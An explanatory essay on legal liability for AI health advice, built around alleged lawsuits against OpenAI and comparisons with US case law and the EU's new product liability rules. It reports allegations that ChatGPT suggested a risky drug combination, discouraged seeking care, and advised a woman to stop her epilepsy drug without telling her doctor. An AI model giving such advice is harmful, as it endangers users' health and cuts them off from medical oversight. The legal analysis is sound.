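Several people have sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT. Their suits are among many against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on a single day in October, over various alleged wrongs. The accounts below are allegations.

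Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. They allege that ChatGPT suggested Xanax for nausea from the kratom, after warning earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives can stop a person's breathing. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes the chat logs. OpenAI replied that the version of ChatGPT involved was no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

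Scott Winters, the former pastor who nearly died of a clot in the lungs, sued OpenAI in July. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which quotes many of the messages, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to rest in a recliner, and suggested that his dizzy spells would become serious only after eight to ten more of them. OpenAI says the chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

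David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose psychiatric drugs and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalized for mental health problems soon after he started consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

Bowen Wan, 31, took lamotrigine for epilepsy and worried that it affected her speech in job interviews. She died in February 2026, about four weeks after starting a plan to stop taking the drug, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT planned the reduction from 400 milligrams a day to nothing over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the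 case "incredibly heartbreaking" and again noted that the version of ChatGPT was old.

Withdrawing an old version may matter if a court is considering whether to order changes to the product. It doesn't help OpenAI much against a claim for compensation, which depends on the version the person used.

As reported, all four suits concern health advice, and none is based on a claim that ChatGPT searched the research and misreported it. Wan's is the closest to the case of the woman with the clot, because both had to decide whether to stop a long-term drug. The official drug label covers part of Wan's question. It calls for reducing lamotrigine in stages over at least two weeks, by about half each week, and the 25-day taper was longer than that. Her parents may therefore have a better argument about the alleged advice to stop the drug secretly and without medical supervision than about the speed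 of the taper.

Winters's case shows how hard it can be to prove causation even with a full chat log. His doctors thought the clots came from lack of movement, which suggests that the advice to rest may have contributed. But they thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, ChatGPT's advice didn't cause the first clots, though better advice might have led someone to find them. OpenAI could also point out that an ambulance crew had examined him in June and thought him stable, and that he was too dizzy to move much, whatever ChatGPT advised.

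### Negligence and what a company could foresee

A company can deny that it had a duty to prevent harm it couldn't foresee. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The defense is much weaker for health advice. OpenAI advertises this use of ChatGPT and publishes the number of people who ask health questions. Users also act on the answers. In *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Hansen cites a survey in which 52% of Americans had checked symptoms with AI. A third of those said they would skip or delay care if it told them care was unnecessary.

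A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, as PPC Land notes. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the user was partly to blame.

The woman with the clot would need to identify a precaution the company should have taken. She might argue that the advisor should have shown each trial's eligibility criteria, which would have revealed that the trials excluded people with an earlier stomach bleed. The company could answer that no competitor did this. Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes for corporate defense lawyers, points out that compliance with industry standards counts as evidence in a company's favor but doesn't decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios to receive storm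 warnings, even though few owners supplied them. The company would have a stronger defense if it could show that it had tested its advisor and that the error was rare and hard to prevent.

### Whether the chatbot is a product

A strict liability claim for defective design requires a product. California has two tests for whether a design is defective. One is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under this second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits.

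Winters's lawyers use both tests. Their consumer-expectations argument concerns "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which have little to do with a blood clot and seem to come from a different suit. Their risk-benefit argument is better. They argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI's systems already refused some requests and ended conversations, for example over copyrighted song lyrics. But recognizing a request for song lyrics is far easier than recognizing a clot from a description of dizziness. The lawyers also cite the triage study of ChatGPT Health, but Winters used an earlier model.

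AI companies reply that a chatbot provides a service, like a telephone advice line, and that customers of a service have to prove negligence. Lanphear describes three ways in which courts have approached such arguments about software:

- Some compare each disputed feature, such as parental controls, with a physical object.
- Some ask whether the whole app resembles a product. A federal court in Florida decided in 2024 that the dating app Grindr did, because its maker had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it.
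- Some allow claims about how the software works but not about the ideas it expresses.

A federal judge in Florida took the third approach in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let most claims proceed and treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in its conversations. This early ruling didn't decide whether the app was defective, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

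The distinction between an expressed idea and a software defect would be hard to apply to an AI evidence advisor. The sentence "The lower dose caused no more bleeding" looks like an expressed idea, while the lack of a check for retracted trials looks like a defect. The same injury could come from both, so a good lawyer would base the claim on the missing check.

### A mushroom guide and a chatbot

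US courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and both needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited it.

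The appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers physical things, such as a book's paper and binding, but not the ideas in the book. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from publishing useful information, which would conflict with the values behind the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

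The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools that people use directly to find their way, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

An AI evidence advisor resembles the book when it explains how trials of blood thinners work. When it reads the woman's records and recommends a dose, it seems closer to the compass, because she follows the result instead of learning how to work it out.

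The company also differs from Putnam. It built the system that composed the answer, so it resembles an author more than a distributor. A mushroom guide has the same text for every reader, and its publisher doesn't know who will pick what. The advisor wrote its answer for one person and had a record of her stomach bleed. Doctors are already liable for careless personal advice, even though that advice also consists of words. Free speech therefore doesn't obviously protect a personal recommendation.

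The company's best reply is that a doctor advises a few thousand people but a chatbot answers hundreds of millions, and fear of lawsuits could lead the company to withhold information that helps most of them. This is a serious concern, but it's a better argument for limiting damages or protecting general information than for exempting every personal recommendation.

Companies might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It can protect a search engine when a page in its results is wrong. Lanphear expects it to be of limited use to AI companies because the model produces the answer itself. It might still protect a company whose advisor quotes a website word for word, but it would be much less likely to do so when the advisor draws its own conclusion from ten trials, even if other people conducted every trial.

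### Warnings, disclaimers and the user's own choices

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't tell users clearly enough. ChatGPT displayed a short notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Tech Justice Law calls the notice "small" and "meager", and alleges that ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor less often the more Winters used it.

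A better label might not have helped him. People at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, and his wife is a nurse, yet they couldn't persuade him. His lawyers could answer that ChatGPT had led him to discount other people's advice, but that argument is more about the design than the label.

A specific warning could have more effect than a general one. If the advisor warns the woman with the clot that the trials excluded people who have had a stomach bleed, she knows what to ask her doctor. She can't act on "This answer may contain mistakes," because that is true of every answer. A drug company can't print a separate leaflet for every patient, but an advisor with access to her records can write a warning specific to her, so a court could reasonably expect more than a general notice.

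Companies also use disclaimers to argue that the user agreed not to rely on the answers. Lanphear points out that a chatbot may contradict the small print when someone asks whether it is giving medical advice, and that courts have been skeptical when a product's design invites the use that its terms prohibit. The terms may also limit damages or require private arbitration. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a hospital form in which patients gave up the right to sue for negligence, because patients need the service and can't bargain over the terms. The comparison with a hospital is weaker for people who use a chatbot by choice, but fairly strong for someone who can't afford a doctor.

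When the company and the user are both at fault, California courts reduce the user's award by her share of the fault. If a jury put her losses at $500,000 and held her 30% responsible for not asking her doctor, she would receive $350,000. The jury would have to decide how much checking to expect from a patient. The experiments suggest that most people without medical training couldn't have found the mistake, but they wouldn't need that training to ask a doctor.

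### Advice without a licence

The plaintiffs in all four suits also claim, in some form, that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Wan's parents make this claim about the tapering schedule, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Under California law, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. The company then has to show that it acted with due care.

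This would save Winters from having to prove what a careful AI company would have done. But he relies partly on the California law that bars AI from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice, and that law took effect in January 2026, about six months after his clot. Wan's alleged tapering plan began on 16 January, so her parents wouldn't have this timing problem. They would still have to show that ChatGPT implied its advice came from a licensed human, and sounding like an expert may not be enough.

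The older ban on unlicensed practice was in force throughout, but the lack of a licence may not have caused the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient claimed an unlicensed chiropractor had paralyzed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence alone didn't prove negligence and that she had to show the treatment was unskillful. New York later changed this rule by statute, and California courts might not follow the court's decision. The reasoning still seems right for chatbots, because a licence wouldn't correct a misreading of the clinical trials.

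The theory also applies to both good and bad advice. If a personal recommendation about a blood thinner is illegal without a licence, it is illegal even when it's correct, so a company can't make its advisor's recommendations legal by making them more accurate.

### Where the doctor stands

Suppose the woman shows the chatbot's answer to her doctor, who agrees with it and prescribes the lower dose. The doctor is now responsible for the prescription. In malpractice cases, courts generally judge doctors by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, so the chatbot's recommendation is not a defense in itself.

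In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out what this means for doctors who receive AI advice:

| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Good outcome | Injury, doctor liable |
| Standard care, but wrong for this patient | Injury, doctor not liable | Good outcome |
| Unusual care, and right | Good outcome | Injury, doctor not liable |
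| Unusual care, and wrong | Injury, doctor liable | Good outcome |

A doctor is liable only if they depart from standard care and harm the patient. The table assumes that a doctor who rejects advice to give standard care gives nonstandard care, and that a doctor who rejects advice to give nonstandard care gives standard care. The legally safest policy for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm what most doctors already do. But an evidence advisor is most useful when new trials support a different treatment from the usual one, and following its advice then puts the doctor at legal risk.

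Juries may be more forgiving than the table suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting AI advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, so the result is only a rough guide.

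Doctors who ignore correct advice have a different problem, because the software keeps a record of what it advised. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. If an advisor warned about the woman's stomach bleed and the doctor dismissed the warning, her lawyer would show it to the jury. To protect themselves, doctors may follow warnings they think are wrong or order extra tests.

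A doctor who signs off on advice that nobody could have checked in the time available is in the hardest position, since reading ten trials takes hours and a consultation takes minutes. Courts don't expect the impossible, but they do consider whether relying on unchecked advice was reasonable. The doctor could defend that reliance more easily if the hospital had tested the product on similar questions, or if the answer agreed with a current guideline. Otherwise, the doctor would do better to ask a specialist or tell the patient that the answer is unchecked.

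The company may blame the doctor. In most US states, a drug maker can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is supposed to pass the information on. A company that sells an advisor to doctors could make a similar argument. It could add that it showed its sources, which it already needs to do to stay outside the device rules. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

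Patients may have a better claim against the hospital. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and in many states it is also liable for its own negligence, which could include choosing an AI advisor without testing it. It also has more time to evaluate an advisor than a doctor does between patients, and it can negotiate with the vendor over who pays for mistakes.

### The EU's new product liability rules

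The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, changes the rules on several of these points. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products. A major new model would probably count as a new product, but a small update to an old one might not.

The directive defines software as a product. Under its preamble, this includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A company therefore can't avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

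Information, however, is not a product under the directive. The preamble excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. This fits a 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product.

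AI companies will presumably argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. That argument seems weaker for software whose purpose is to produce advice, because an evidence advisor that misreports trials does not do what it is made to do, whereas a newspaper still works as it should when an article in it is wrong. Until courts decide the question, it is probably the biggest uncertainty in how the directive applies to these systems.

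If the directive does apply, it would help a European patient in the position of the woman with the clot in three ways.

First, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as a log of the trials its advisor opened. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

Second, the court can presume part of her case, though the company can try to rebut this. The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect,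 or its link to her injury, is likely. The company could use base rates to dispute causation. If 2 in 100 people bleed without the drug and 3 in 100 bleed with it, the drug probably didn't cause her bleed.

Third, the company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for injuries. The preamble adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so warning users about every possible error wouldn't protect the company. Courts can still reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

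### Whether liability rewards better checking

Liability should encourage companies to check their advisors, but it can also encourage them to refuse questions. The earlier example of when an advisor should answer shows why. In that example, wrong advice did 9 units of harm, right advice did 1 unit of good, and a user without a doctor was better off with any answer more than 50% likely to be right.

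Suppose the company earns 0.1 units from each answer. If it had to pay for all the harm from wrong advice, 9 units per wrong answer, it would answer only when it was about 99% sure, because 1 − 0.1/9 is 0.989. The user without a doctor would get no answer in most cases, and generally couldn't sue over a refusal. If only one wrong answer in 100 led to full payment, a wrong answer would cost the company 0.09 units on average, less than it earns from answering, so it would answer everything.

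The same calculation applies to checking advice. In the earlier example, review by a second model cut the share of wrong advice from 10% to 6%. That would save the company 0.36 units an answer if it paid for all the harm, but only 0.0036 if it paid for harm once in 100 times. If the review costs 0.01 units an answer, it makes financial sense only in the first case, while a disclaimer costs almost nothing in either.

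For errors in reading research, US law is probably closer to the second case. Few users would learn that a trial had excluded people like them, and fewer still could prove that it mattered. A death after a drug combination is easier to connect to a chat log. Lawsuits therefore give companies much more reason to improve how they handle emergencies and drug combinations than to check whether an answer reports the certainty of the evidence correctly.

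The orders claimants seek would also produce more refusals. Tech Justice Law asks the court to require OpenAI to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way users can't bypass. This might have protected Winters, but it would prevent the woman with the clot from getting a sound summary of her options. The complaint also asks that OpenAI pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. This is a better request because the audits would at least produce evidence about accuracy, though much would depend on what counts as safe.

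The suits don't seem to have made OpenAI retreat so far. It released Health in ChatGPT to US adults the day after Winters sued. According to his complaint, the company changed its usage policy in October 2025 to prohibit users from getting personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. If so, OpenAI now discourages such advice in its policy while offering a product that helps people weigh their treatment options, which protects the company more than the user. However, OpenAI reports that it has kept improving how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

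Testing can create legal risk. Winters's lawyers cite OpenAI's published account of GPT-4o, which called for more research on health uses, as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that measures how often its advisor misreports trials gives future claimants a number to quote, so companies might decide that it's safer not to measure. The EU's disclosure rule doesn't fully solve this, since a company can only hand over evidence that it has. But under the directive, not knowing is unlikely to protect a company, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that it was careless.

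Lawmakers could encourage companies to check their advisors by limiting damages for those whose advisors pass independent audits and that publish the results. The limit would have to depend on the right tests. Testing the advisor on patients whom the trials had excluded might have caught the error before the woman with the clot bled, but exam questions would not have shown whether it could handle her case.
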